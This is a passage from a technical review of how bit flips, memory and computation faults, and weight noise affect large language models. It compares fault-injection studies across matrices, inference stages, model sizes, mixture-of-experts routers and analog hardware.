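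The harm a fault does varies more between matrices than between blocks. Huang and colleagues injected computation faults into each part of the last block and tested the models on BoolQ. Faults in the down projection did the most harm, lowering accuracy by 7 to 10 points from the fault-free scores, to 76.78% for Phi, 72.13% for DeepSeek and 74.58% for Gemma. Faults in the matrices that widen the vector did the least harm, and faults in the normalisation steps and the query, key and value matrices fell in between.

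The researchers attribute the greater harm from down-projection faults to the change in dimension. In Phi, the widening matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 16,384, which they say averages errors out, while the down projection concentrates them. This explanation fits poorly with how they injected the faults. Their tool corrupts a matrix's output after the multiplication, so a fault in the down projection's output never passes through the reduction in dimension. A fault in the widening matrix's output does pass through it, yet does less harm.

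Spreading an error over many entries also gives less protection than it seems. Suppose an error δ in the widened vector reaches the down projection, whose weights have a typical size of 0.02. The error shifts each of the 3,072 outputs by about 0.02δ, and together these shifts have a length of 0.02 × √3,072 × δ, or about 1.1δ. Normalisation depends on the length of the whole vector, so a large error shrinks the correct information about as much when it is spread over 3,072 entries as when it is confined to one.

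A better explanation is that the down projection writes straight into the residual stream, so an error in its output is added at full size. An error in the widened vector goes through the gating step first, which can shrink it. Half of Phi's widened numbers are gate values, which go through the function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) before they multiply the other half. If a gate value is −3, the function returns −0.14, so an error in the number it multiplies shrinks to about a seventh of its size. If a fault turns the gate value itself into a huge negative number, the function returns almost zero.

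Sun, Zhu and colleagues reached a similar rule by experiment. They protected a model with range restriction, which checks a layer's outputs and pulls any extreme value back within set bounds. They removed the protection from one type of matrix at a time and injected faults throughout the model. When GPT-J-6B answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, the rate of wrong answers was 0.29% to 0.38% with the query, key or first feed-forward matrix unprotected. The rate was 0.75% to 1.82% with the value matrix, attention output projection or second feed-forward matrix unprotected. They judged answers by meaning, so a harmless rewording did not count as wrong.

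From this they derived the rule that a matrix is critical if no scaling step or activation function comes between it and the next matrix. The table shows the rule applied to a Llama-type model.

| Matrix | What happens to its output next | Critical by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key | Scaling and conversion into attention shares | No |
| Value | Attention blends it and passes it to the output projection | Yes |
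| Attention output projection | Enters the residual stream | Yes |
| Gate | Passes through an activation function | No |
| Up projection | Multiplied by the activated gate | Yes |
| Down projection | Enters the residual stream | Yes |

The up projection counts directly against the dimension explanation, because it widens the vector and is still critical. But it does not contradict Huang and colleagues' measurements, because Phi combines the gate and up projections in one matrix, so their score for that matrix averages a critical half and a non-critical half.

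The query and key matrices probably tolerate faults more because the model converts attention scores into shares that add up to 1 than because it scales the scores first. Scaling divides the scores by the square root of the vector length in each attention head, which is only about 11 for a length of 128. Even if an extreme query or key sends attention to the wrong token, the result is still a weighted average of normal value vectors. An extreme value vector, by contrast, enters that average directly.

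The ranking may not carry over to an unprotected model. Outputs of the query, key and first feed-forward matrices more often lie between 1 and 2 in magnitude, where flipping the top exponent bit of a float16 number usually gives NaN. The protection on the other layers replaces NaN with zero, and the residual stream supplies much of the missing information. Without this replacement, the NaN would spread and these matrices would appear more dangerous.

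### Protecting part of the arithmetic

Huang and colleagues tested whether guarding a few matrices would prevent most of the loss. Their checksum method verifies a product Y = AW by adding up each column of the input A, multiplying those sums by W, and comparing the result with the column sums of Y. For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and W has rows (1, 0) and (2, 1), then Y has rows (5, 2) and (11, 4). The column sums of A are (4, 6), and multiplying them by W gives (16, 6), which matches the column sums of Y. If a fault turns the 11 into 19, the first column of Y adds up to 24 instead of 16, and the check fails.

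They applied the check only to matrices that keep or reduce the dimension, which in Phi are the attention output projection and the down projection. This prevented from 80.04% (Gemma on HumanEval) to 90.31% (Phi on GSM8K) of the accuracy loss, although the protected matrices accounted for only 30.56% to 32.14% of the matrix arithmetic. That share is an estimate of the check's overhead based on operation counts, not a measurement of the extra running time.

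The result is good evidence that the damage is concentrated in a few places, but it doesn't show why. Both protected matrices write into the residual stream, so the test supports that explanation as much as the one based on dimension. The concentration may also be weaker than it looks. If the researchers chose among Phi's four main matrices with equal probability, half of the faults in those matrices hit the protected pair, even though the pair does less than a third of the computation.

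Sun, Zhu and colleagues offer independent support. They restricted the range of only the matrices they identified as critical, which reduced the rate of wrong answers by an average of 92.92% across seven models and three datasets and added 3.42% to the running time. These matrices include the value matrix and the up projection, which Huang and colleagues left out.

Checksums of this kind detect computation faults but miss a weight that was corrupted before the computation began. The program uses the same faulty W on both sides of the comparison, so the sums still match. To catch a memory fault, an operator would need a checksum of the weights taken before the fault.

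All these experiments leave out the output head, the final matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary its score. Chai and colleagues found it the most vulnerable component in all six of their models, with a rate above 0.18 in Qwen3-0.6B. Attention and feed-forward parts had rates of about 0.03 to 0.06, and normalisation was generally below 0.02. An error in the head changes a score directly, and no later step can correct it. Many errors there are still harmless. For example, a fault that makes one token's score hugely negative changes the output only if that token would otherwise have been chosen.

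### When memory faults are worse

Sun and colleagues found that memory faults were worse than computation faults on average, even when both flipped two bits. Huang and colleagues found that which kind is worse depends on the stage and the task. The table gives their accuracy results, averaged over three models.

| Task | Stage of fault | No fault | Computation fault | Memory fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
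| ARC | Prefill | 76.31% | 75.73% | 74.93% |
| ARC | First token | 76.31% | 73.41% | 75.82% |
| ARC | Decode | 76.31% | 76.22% | 76.31% |
| GSM8K | Prefill | 61.22% | 60.39% | 59.29% |
| GSM8K | First token | 61.22% | 59.97% | 59.02% |
| GSM8K | Decode | 61.22% | 60.47% | 60.23% |
| HumanEval | Prefill | 42.43% | 40.18% | 38.23% |
| HumanEval | First token | 42.43% | 38.48% | 37.43% |
| HumanEval | Decode | 42.43% | 41.99% | 41.85% |

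At the first token, computation faults did more harm than memory faults on all nine multiple-choice tasks. During prefill, memory faults did more harm on seven of the nine. On the four generative tasks, memory faults did more harm at every stage.

Memory faults usually do more harm because they reach more tokens, both in the prompt and in a long answer.

That advantage disappears when a single token decides the answer. At the first-token stage of a multiple-choice question, both kinds of fault affect one token in one pass, and the computation fault usually causes the larger error. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small float16 weight multiplies one term of the sum, Wᵢⱼxⱼ, by 65,536, while flipping the same bit in the layer's output multiplies the whole sum by that factor, provided the sum is below 1 in magnitude. A sum of 4,096 similar terms is typically 64 times as large as one term, so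 the error is typically 64 times as large too. Huang and colleagues attribute the reversal to memory faults needing time to take effect, which is consistent with this account but omits the difference in error size.

The same reasoning reconciles their results with those of Sun and colleagues, who found memory faults worse than computation faults on multiple-choice tasks as well. Sun and colleagues did not aim their computation faults at the last prompt token, and a random fault in the pass that processes a 500-token prompt has only a one in 500 chance of hitting that token.

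### Is the first token especially fragile?

Huang and colleagues call the first-token stage especially vulnerable, while Sun, Zhu and colleagues call the effect of faults on the first token negligible. The two groups define this stage differently. Huang and colleagues include only the last prompt token, whereas Sun, Zhu and colleagues include the whole pass over the prompt, where a random fault usually hits a token that does not directly determine the next word.

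The tasks also differ. The first token is often the answer itself in a multiple-choice test, but in open question answering it may be a word such as "the", and the model can still reach the right answer after getting that word wrong. When Sun, Zhu and colleagues injected faults only during the first pass of OPT-6.7B and replaced NaN values with zero, fewer than 0.5% of runs gave a wrong answer. Without protection, faults at random points in the run led to wrong answers in 2.62% to 8.56% of runs, depending on the type of bit flip.

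The first pass made up only 0.6% to 8.33% of the running time on an A100 GPU, for outputs of 60 or 180 tokens. Faults strike at random times, so few of them fall in this pass.

For long answers, the time spent in each stage matters more than the stage's sensitivity to faults. On GSM8K, a computation fault lowered the score by an average of 1.25 points at the first token and 0.75 points during decoding. If an answer has 180 tokens and each takes equal time, decoding receives 179 times as many faults as the first-token stage and contributes about 107 times as much to the expected drop in score.

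### Early and late decoding

The decode results in the table probably understate how harmful faults during decoding can be. In multiple-choice tests, the model has usually given its answer before decoding begins, so a fault comes too late to affect it. On HumanEval, Huang and colleagues allowed up to 512 output tokens and chose the step at random, so when a program was shorter, some faults fell on steps that did not affect it.

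In a separate test, the researchers ran Phi on GSM8K and HumanEval and injected faults at decode steps 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. The model recovered less often from faults at the earlier steps, and memory faults were slightly more harmful than computation faults. The researchers suggest that early tokens set up the problem or the line of reasoning, while later ones fill in details. An early error also has more time to spread, because each later token can attend to a wrong word or a corrupted cache entry.

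Only two of the steps tested in the single GSM8K answer discussed earlier were sensitive to faults, so position alone does not determine the risk.

### Faults in the cache

A fault in the key-value cache falls between a memory fault and a computation fault. The corrupted number stays in memory, but it belongs to one token in one conversation, and it disappears when the system discards that conversation's cache.

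Huang and colleagues flipped bits in the key-value cache and tested the models on ARC. Accuracy fell by 0.23 points for DeepSeek and 0.78 for Phi, less than it did with faults in weights. Keys and values were about equally sensitive: Phi scored 84.16% with faults in keys and 84.28% with faults in values. A corrupted entry affects the answer only through later tokens' attention to it, and many prompt tokens receive little attention.

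The results varied between layers. Phi scored 82.50% with faults in layer 8's cache but only 73.33% with faults in layer 9's. Huang and colleagues suggest that some layers' caches hold more important context, but the gap could also be noise. The scores match 99/120 and 88/120, so each may come from as few as 120 trials. With 120 trials each, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 10 points if the samples are independent, slightly more than the 9.17-point gap.

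The cache matters despite its low sensitivity because it can grow very large. Phi stores 3,072 key entries and 3,072 value entries per token in each of its 32 blocks, which takes about 393 kilobytes per token at 16 bits per entry. Around 19,000 cached tokens, whether in one long conversation or many short ones, take up as much memory as Phi's 3.8 billion weights and would receive as many faults at the same rate per bit.

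### Generating the first token twice

Huang and colleagues also tested a check aimed at the start of the answer. The model processes the prompt as usual and produces its first token. The system then reuses the cache to run the last prompt token again and compares the two results. If they differ, it discards the run and starts again. The second pass handles only one token, so it increased the time to the first token by 3.37%.

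The check caught 82.20% of the harmful computation faults that the researchers injected during prefill and the first-token stage. Most of the faults it missed had corrupted the cache during prefill, so both passes read the same bad cache and could produce the same wrong token. A weight corrupted before the first pass causes the same problem, since both passes use it.

The method also assumes greedy decoding, because a model that samples its tokens can produce different tokens on two runs without any fault. It does not protect later tokens, which receive most of the faults in a long answer. Repeating every decode step to protect them would roughly double the decoding time.

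## Whether larger models are more robust

Large models contain many redundant parameters, as Liu and Chen note, so people often expect them to withstand random bit flips. But larger models also store more bits that can flip. Comparing models of different sizes therefore requires measuring both how sensitive each model is to a single fault and how many faults it is likely to have, and most experiments measure only sensitivity.

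### How exposure grows with size

In bfloat16, a model with 1.5 billion weights stores 24 billion bits, and one with 32 billion weights stores 512 billion. At a bit error rate of 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion, the expected numbers of flipped bits are

24 × 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² = 0.024 and 512 × 10⁹ × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.51.

The chance of at least one flip is 2.4% in the smaller model and 40% in the larger one. The larger model has 21 times as many flips on average, so each flip would have to do 1/21 as much damage for the average total damage to be the same in both models.

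A server with room for one copy of the 32B model could instead hold 21 copies of the 1.5B model. The server's memory would have about the same number of faults either way, but with the small copies, each fault could affect only the roughly 5% of users assigned to that copy, rather than every user.

In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the number of chances for a computation fault also grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights. This is because each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, and a fault can occur in any of these operations.

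Memory errors are already a practical problem in the largest systems. *RangeGuard* (2026) reports that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted a 54-day training run of Llama 3 405B 72 times. The run used 16,384 GPUs, so each GPU caused an interruption only about once every 34 years on average.

### One fault at a time

Sun and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on four multiple-choice tests. They injected one fault per run regardless of model size, so they measured sensitivity to faults while holding exposure fixed. They found no clear relationship between size and loss of accuracy. They suggest that errors spread in similar ways because the models share an architecture, and that the models probably had similar training.

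The number format offers another explanation. In bfloat16, most serious damage comes from changes to the top exponent bit, which is one of every 16 bits in a model of any size. Extra width does reduce the relative effect of moderate errors. In a sum of 1,024 similar products, the width of Qwen3-0.6B, an error as large as one product shifts the total by about 3.1% of its usual size, compared with 2.2% for the 2,048 products of Qwen3-1.7B. But moderate errors are mostly harmless anyway, and an error of 10³⁶ is far larger than the rest of the sum at either width.

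Sun and colleagues' evidence is too limited to support their conclusion that scale "does not affect model resilience". Their comparison used multiple-choice tests, which can hide severe damage, and left out GSM8K, where faults had done the most harm. Still, the result makes it unlikely that larger models are robust enough to offset having more weights that faults can hit. If the 1.5B model lost 1.65% of its accuracy, the study's average for multiple-choice tasks, the 32B model would have to lose only 0.08% to offset having about 21 times as many weights. The comparison would probably have shown a difference that large.

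In their overview, however, the same researchers write that larger models become "increasingly vulnerable to memory faults". This is true of total risk, because equal sensitivity and 21 times the exposure give 21 times the expected damage, but their own comparison contradicts it for damage per fault. They make the claim without mentioning exposure, just after reporting the 13.09% loss on GSM8K for a 7B model, the largest they tested on that benchmark.

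Liu and Chen's experiment on 8-bit models tests exposure better because they applied the same bit error rate to every model. Qwen2.5-7B received 18 times as many flips per trial as Qwen2.5-0.5B and collapsed in 34 of 1,000 trials. If a flip were equally dangerous in both models, the smaller one should have collapsed about twice, which it did. The match is partly luck, since two collapses are compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 per 1,000 trials.

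Their other models do not follow the pattern. Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B collapsed once each, although the larger one received nearly seven times as many flips, and OPT-125M collapsed most often despite being the smallest. Differences between model families can evidently matter more than size. Agarwal and colleagues, who worked with much smaller models, also found that the effect of size depended on training. Among models fine-tuned to fill in missing words, silent data corruptions were more common in larger ones.

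### Crashes in small and large models

Chai and colleagues compared two model sizes in each of three families and found that the larger model always had the lower failure rate. Qwen3-0.6B had the highest rate of all six models. Their failure rate counts crashes as well as silent data corruptions, so the result is not clear evidence that redundancy makes larger models more robust.

With one fault per run, an average of 21.7% of runs failed, mostly by crashing. If about 1.1% of runs ended in silent corruption, as estimated earlier, crashes made up 95% of the failures. Even if the 200 corruptions behind that estimate came from each model rather than from all six combined, crashes would still make up about 70%. Chai and colleagues traced more than 90% of crashes to causes such as invalid addresses, invalid register numbers and illegal operands. A model's redundancy cannot prevent such a crash,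 because the program stops before later layers can absorb the error.

The larger models may simply run a safer mix of GPU instructions. Chai and colleagues found that matrix-multiplication instructions were among the least likely to cause a failure, while the instructions often used to calculate addresses were among the most likely. Larger models use larger matrices, so multiplication probably makes up a larger share of their instructions.

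Suppose a fault causes a failure 10% of the time in a multiplication instruction and 50% of the time in an address instruction. A small model with 70% multiplication instructions and 30% address instructions would have a failure rate of 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%. A larger model with an 80:20 mix would have a rate of 18%, even though it tolerates wrong numbers no better than the small one.

The results by bit position fit this account. When Chai and colleagues flipped bits 16 to 28 of a register, Qwen3-0.6B crashed in 28.85% of runs on average, while silent corruptions at those positions were rare in every model. To separate the two effects, they could apply the smaller model's failure rate for each instruction to the larger model's instruction mix.

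### Components, layers and tasks

Chai and colleagues' component measurements are more informative about the models themselves. As with blocks, they counted only runs in which the fault changed the component's own output. Component vulnerability fell with model size in GPT2 and Qwen3 but rose in Llama 3.2.

| Family | Parameters | Growth in size | Change in vulnerability | Growth × vulnerability |
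|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2 | 124M to 774M | 6.2 times | −43.75% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 | 0.59B to 1.72B | 2.9 times | −46.26% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.23B to 3.21B | 2.6 times | +14.63% | 3.0 |

The last column estimates how many times more corrupted outputs the larger model would produce if computation faults increased in proportion to its parameters. This ratio is above 1 in every family, so even the large drops in vulnerability would not offset the extra faults. The estimate is rough because the measure leaves out faults that disappear inside a component.

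The rise in Llama 3.2 could easily be noise. At a corruption rate of 1.1%, 5,000 runs would produce about 55 wrong outputs per model. With counts that small, chance alone could produce anything from a 31% fall to a 45% rise between two equally vulnerable models. The falls in GPT2 and Qwen3 are outside that range, so they are more likely to be real.

The layer results, by contrast, suggest that larger models are less robust. Chai and colleagues report that as a model grows, the overall pattern across layers stays much the same, but the peaks at critical layers get higher. They also say that GPT2-large has a "markedly higher overall error rate" than GPT2, although their component results show it to be less vulnerable in every component.

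The higher peaks could be due to chance, because a model with more layers gets fewer trials per layer. Suppose every layer has a true error rate of 5%. With 20 usable trials in each of 36 layers, the chance that at least one layer has an observed rate of 20% or more is 44%. With 60 trials in each of 12 layers, that chance is below 0.1%.

This does not explain a higher overall rate, but the method of averaging might. If one layer has three errors in 10 trials and another has two in 90, the average of the two rates is 16%, while the rate across all 100 trials is 5%. GPT2-large could therefore look fragile in the layer results but robust in the component results if its worst layers had few trials. Chai and colleagues do not discuss the conflict, so it is unclear which result to trust.

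The researchers' results by task are inconclusive. The larger model was less reliable than the smaller one in 11 of 18 combinations of family and task. If either model were equally likely to be more reliable, a count of 11 or more would occur about 24% of the time. GSM8K was the only task on which the larger model did worse in all three families, but the researchers tested each model on only one GSM8K problem.

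### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, because a small matrix called the router determines which of several parallel feed-forward networks, or experts, process it. A fault in one expert does not directly affect tokens routed only to other experts. The two studies that compared these models with dense ones reported conflicting results on multiple-choice tests.

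| | Sun and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model | Community-published Llama 3.2 model, 18.4B | Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, 41.9B |
| Dense model | Llama 3.2 3B | Phi-3.5-mini, 3.8B |
| Memory fault | Two bits in one weight | One bit in one weight |
| Tests | MMLU, ARC, translation, question answering | ARC, BoolQ |
| Multiple-choice result | Slightly less robust than dense | More robust to memory faults, similar for computation faults |
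| Generation result | More robust than dense | Not tested |

Sun and colleagues attribute their results to how often tokens use the faulty expert. Their model uses two of eight experts per token, so about a quarter of the prompt's tokens pass through a given expert directly. The error then spreads to other tokens and changes which experts they use in later blocks. The model usually answers a multiple-choice question after this first pass over the prompt. When the model generates text, each later token has only about a one in four chance of using the faulty expert.

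The explanation works better for generation than for multiple choice. A mixture-of-experts model should have an advantage over a dense model, because a faulty weight in one expert directly affects only the tokens that use that expert, while every token in a dense model passes through the faulty weight. The mixture-of-experts model can do worse only if the harm from changed expert choices outweighs this advantage, and Sun and colleagues did not measure this on the multiple-choice tests.

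Huang and colleagues found the opposite for memory faults. The table gives the accuracy lost in their experiment, in percentage points.

| Test and stage | Fault | Dense | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, prefill | Memory | 1.38 | 0.66 |
| ARC, first token | Memory | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| BoolQ, prefill | Memory | 2.33 | 1.50 |
| BoolQ, first token | Memory | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| ARC, prefill | Computation | 1.12 | 1.30 |
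| ARC, first token | Computation | 3.44 | 2.59 |
| BoolQ, prefill | Computation | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| BoolQ, first token | Computation | 4.65 | 3.87 |

They attribute the smaller losses from memory faults to idle experts, because only 20–30% of the experts were active on these tests. Idle experts can't mask computation faults, which occur only in computations that run. If faults in idle experts were harmless and all else were equal, memory faults would cause 20–30% of the dense model's losses, but they caused 48–89%. One reason may be that some faults hit the attention matrices, which every token uses.

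The larger model has a smaller loss per fault, but it also has 11 times as many weights to corrupt, so its expected damage works out to 5 to 10 times that of the dense model. This estimate is probably too high. Huang and colleagues chose a component first and then a location within it, so their faults may have hit the experts less often than faults spread evenly over all the bits would.

The studies differ in too many ways to show which result is typical. The "8X3B" in the name of Sun and colleagues' model suggests that someone built it from eight 3B models, while Microsoft developed Phi-3.5-MoE as part of its own model series. Experts assembled from similar models might respond to faults differently than experts trained together. The studies also had only one test in common, ARC.

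### Faults in the router

The router gives expert k a score rₖ = Σⱼ Rₖⱼxⱼ and sends the token to the experts with the highest scores. An error δ in Rₖⱼ shifts that expert's score by δxⱼ for every token. If the model uses two experts per token and the top three scores are 2.1, 1.8 and 1.7, raising the third score by 0.15 makes the router choose the third expert instead of the second.

Sun and colleagues injected two-bit memory faults into only the routers of their model while it translated text. The choice of experts changed in 78.6% of trials. At least one output token also changed in 47.4% of those trials, or about 37% of all trials.

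The 78.6% figure is high partly because it counts every trial in which even one routing decision changes. A 50-token text passing through 28 blocks involves 1,400 routing decisions. If a fault had a 0.1% chance of changing each one, at least one would change in 75% of trials.

A different expert can be as good as the usual one, or better, which may help explain why so many changes of expert left the text intact. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) compared the routes that four models normally use with alternatives that need the same amount of computation. The usual routes were good for tokens the models predicted confidently, but better routes consistently existed for uncertain tokens in difficult reasoning. The study did not inject faults, so it cannot show how often a fault would lead to a harmless route.

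Translation quality fell by 2.1% on BLEU and 1.8% on chrF++. If all the BLEU loss came from the 37% of trials in which both the choice of experts and the text changed, those translations lost an average of 5.6%. Huang and colleagues warn that a router fault can severely damage performance, but the average loss Sun and colleagues measured for router faults is close to the 2.28% they measured across all their experiments. Routers hold less than 0.1% of Phi-3.5-MoE's parameters, so fewer than one in 1,000 random memory faults would hit a router, and protecting them would add little overhead.

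### Evidence above 32 billion parameters

Few fault-injection studies from 2025 and 2026 test models with more than 32 billion parameters. Phi-3.5-MoE has more than that in total, but it uses only some of its weights for each token. In *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. After 5,000 bit flips, the smallest model had an accuracy of 0.048 and the largest 0.584.

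That comparison favours the larger model, because the same number of flips corrupts a 47 times smaller share of its weights. Comparing models with the same density of flips is fairer. A 7B model with 500 flips had an accuracy of 0.407, and the 70B model still did better with 5,000 flips, which is the same density. But larger models usually score higher even without faults, and the study does not give fault-free scores for this comparison. The study was also designed to demonstrate an attack, and it is unclear whether the flips were random or whether the models came from one family.

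A controlled test would use dense models from one family, trained on the same data for the same length of time and stored in the same number format. Researchers would run it once with one fault per trial, to measure sensitivity to a single fault, and once at a fixed bit error rate, to account for larger models receiving more faults. They would choose fault locations evenly across all stored bits and use questions that every model answers correctly without faults. The models would write out their answers, and the researchers would count crashes, meaningless text and fluent mistakes separately.

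The number of trials needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the collapse rate from 1% to 0.5%, researchers would need about 4,700 trials per model. They would also need several separately trained models of each size, because a single model might be fragile for reasons unrelated to its size.

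## What continuous weight noise shows

Weight noise changes every weight slightly, whereas a bit flip changes only one. Researchers add noise to imitate analog chips, which never store a weight exactly, and to find out how much the weights can change before the model behaves differently.

### Additive and multiplicative noise

Additive noise turns a weight w into w + σz. Multiplicative noise turns it into w(1 + σz), so larger weights get larger errors. In both formulas, σ sets the strength of the noise and z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

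The effect of a noise level such as σ = 0.005 depends on how large the weights are, so researchers often scale additive noise to the model. *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) scaled it to each layer's root-mean-square weight, so at a strength of α = 0.1 the typical error is a tenth of that value. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scaled it to the spread of the weights before training began. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) scaled it to the largest weight in each channel (here, the set of weights that produces one output).

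The table compares the standard deviation of the error under these choices for a layer with a root-mean-square weight of 0.02 and a largest weight of 0.2.

| Noise | Error in a weight of 0.002 | Error in a weight of 0.02 | Error in a weight of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, σ = 0.005 everywhere | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Additive, 10% of the layer's typical weight | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Additive, 2% of the largest weight | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
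| Multiplicative, σ = 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

When weight noise gives each product in a layer's sum its own 10% error, the errors add up in the same way as the products, so the total is off by about 10%, however wide the layer is. The error from a single wrong weight, by contrast, becomes small relative to the sum.

### The small-noise estimate

Let L be the model's loss, the average negative log probability that it gives to the correct next token. If the noise adds a small error εᵢ to each weight, then

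L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ.

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. At a minimum every slope is zero, so the middle term disappears. The errors are independent with mean zero, so εᵢεⱼ averages zero when i and j differ, while εᵢ² averages σ². Only the diagonal entries of H remain:

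expected rise in loss ≈ ½σ² Σᵢ Hᵢᵢ = ½σ² tr(H).

The sum of the diagonal entries is the trace, tr(H). For multiplicative noise, each Hᵢᵢ is multiplied by wᵢ².

Suppose the trace is 10,000 and σ is 0.005. The loss then rises by ½ × 0.000025 × 10,000 = 0.125. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so it rises by 13%. Doubling σ quadruples the rise in loss to 0.5, which increases perplexity by 65%.

If the curvature is spread over many weights, the rise in loss is the sum of a huge number of small contributions, so almost every draw of noise gives a result close to the average. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) saw this in practice in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, where different random directions gave nearly identical results.

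The estimate fails when the noise is large enough for higher-order terms to matter. It also fails for accuracy, which changes in steps. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers, so the second derivatives of accuracy are zero almost everywhere. The formula would therefore predict no damage at any noise level.

Trained models are not at a true minimum, so the loss still slopes in some directions. The effect of this slope averages to zero over random weight changes, but an individual change can lower the loss. Chen and colleagues accept that some directions lower the loss, but argue that random noise almost never lines up with them because there are billions of other directions.

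### Why the estimate does not describe bit flips

With noise of σ = 0.005 in a model with 7 billion weights, the largest single error is typically about 0.032. Bit flips can cause much larger errors. For a bfloat16 weight of 0.02, half of the 16 possible flips change the value by 0.01 or less, but flipping the top exponent bit changes it by 6.8 × 10³⁶. The root-mean-square change is therefore about 1.7 × 10³⁶, which doesn't match the change from any single flip and gives a meaningless answer when used in a formula for small errors.

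The formula does apply to the moderate flips. Flipping the sign of a weight of 0.02 changes it by 0.04. At a minimum of the loss, the expected rise in loss from changing one randomly chosen weight by this much is (0.04/0.005)²/7,000,000,000 times the rise from the noise, or about one hundred-millionth as large. A typical moderate flip should therefore barely affect a model that works under this much noise, which agrees with the bit-flip experiments.

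Weight noise also doesn't reveal the danger from super weights, the few weights that Yu and colleagues found a model can't work without. A single exponent flip can reduce one of them to zero, but multiplicative noise with σ = 0.1 would need a draw ten standard deviations below the mean to do the same, which practically never happens.

### Noise in analog chips

An analog in-memory chip multiplies a matrix by a vector inside the memory that holds the matrix. It stores each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and applies each input as a voltage. The currents in a column add up to one output. This saves the energy needed to move weights to a processor, but the stored values are inexact. Programming errors persist until the cell is rewritten, read noise varies from one use to the next, and the conductance of some cells drifts over time.

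Büchel and colleagues found that unmodified language models could not match the accuracy of 4-bit digital models on this kind of hardware. They retrained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B on text the models had generated, adding noise of 2–3% of each channel's largest weight. With realistic analog noise, the retrained models were about as accurate as models with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. Training a model only to tolerate rounding did not protect it against noise. The researchers suggest that such a model adapts to the particular rounding errors, which are the same every time.

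The largest weight in a channel can be many times the typical one, so noise equal to 2% of the largest weight can be a much larger percentage of a typical weight. In the example layer above, it is 20%.

*Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulates Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 on resistive memory one day after programming. Average accuracy fell from 74.4% to 27.0%. The drop includes error from converters that read each output with only 6 bits of precision, so it overstates the effect of weight noise alone.

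Karfakis and Gupta's remedy is to multiply the weight matrix by a rotation before programming the chip and reverse the rotation digitally afterwards. For example, a suitable rotation turns four weights of 8, 0, 0 and 0 into four numbers of size 4. If the noise is 2% of the largest number, its standard deviation falls from 0.16 to 0.08, and by the small-noise estimate the expected damage falls to a quarter. They also subtracted the average input before the analog step and restored its contribution digitally. Together, these changes brought Phi-4 back to 72.2% without retraining, so most of the original loss came from how the chip represented the model.

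Earlier studies of analog computing for large language models covered only models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026).

### Diffusion and autoregressive models

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time and never revise. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills it in over many rounds, usually beginning with the tokens it predicts with the highest confidence. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared the two types under multiplicative noise. They drew one set of random errors per trial and used it for every question and step, which imitates a chip with fixed programming errors. They added no noise to the embeddings or the output head.

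In simulations on eight benchmarks, the two autoregressive models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, scored higher without noise but had lost their lead at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0.3, the two diffusion models were ahead by 20 to 45 percentage points on average, depending on the benchmark. The researchers also ran the matrix multiplications on a cluster of 16 analog chips and the rest of the computation digitally. At an effective noise of 0.15, Llama-3's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.8% to 51.2%, while the diffusion model LLaDA-8B fell from 70.2% to 62.8%.

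Feng and colleagues attribute the difference to the timing of decisions. An autoregressive model commits to a wrong token immediately and builds on it, whereas a diffusion model can leave an uncertain position open until it has more context. They tested this by forcing small diffusion models to commit at a chosen round. Delaying the commitment from round 0 to round 8 reduced later mismatches from 0.835 to 0.265 in a 45-million-parameter model and from 0.85 to 0.30 in a 125-million-parameter model. Drawing new noise in each round gave no consistent advantage, so averaging the noise over rounds can't explain the result.

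Increasing the number of rounds from 64 to 512 also reduced LLaDA's loss from 40.4% to 3.9% of its noise-free score, but generation took nearly eight times as long.

The timing of decisions can't explain all the evidence, though. Among the small models, validation loss rose less for the diffusion models, even though this test measures predictions on an existing text, so neither type of model builds on its own mistakes. The comparison of 8-billion-parameter models has a different weakness. Llama-3 trained on 6.5 times as many tokens as LLaDA, and the longer training may itself have made it more sensitive to noise. Feng and colleagues instead treat the extra training as an advantage that did not make Llama-3 more robust.

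Their results for small models also provide a rough test of the small-noise estimate. If the rise in loss is proportional to σ², we can use the rise at σ = 0.15 to predict the noise level that would raise the loss by 2%, the threshold they used.

| Model | Rise in loss at σ = 0.15 | Predicted σ for a 2% rise | Reported σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, 45M | 1.14% | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Diffusion, 45M | 0.84% | 0.23 | 0.27 |
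| Autoregressive, 125M | 0.75% | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Diffusion, 125M | 0.19% | 0.49 | 0.58 |

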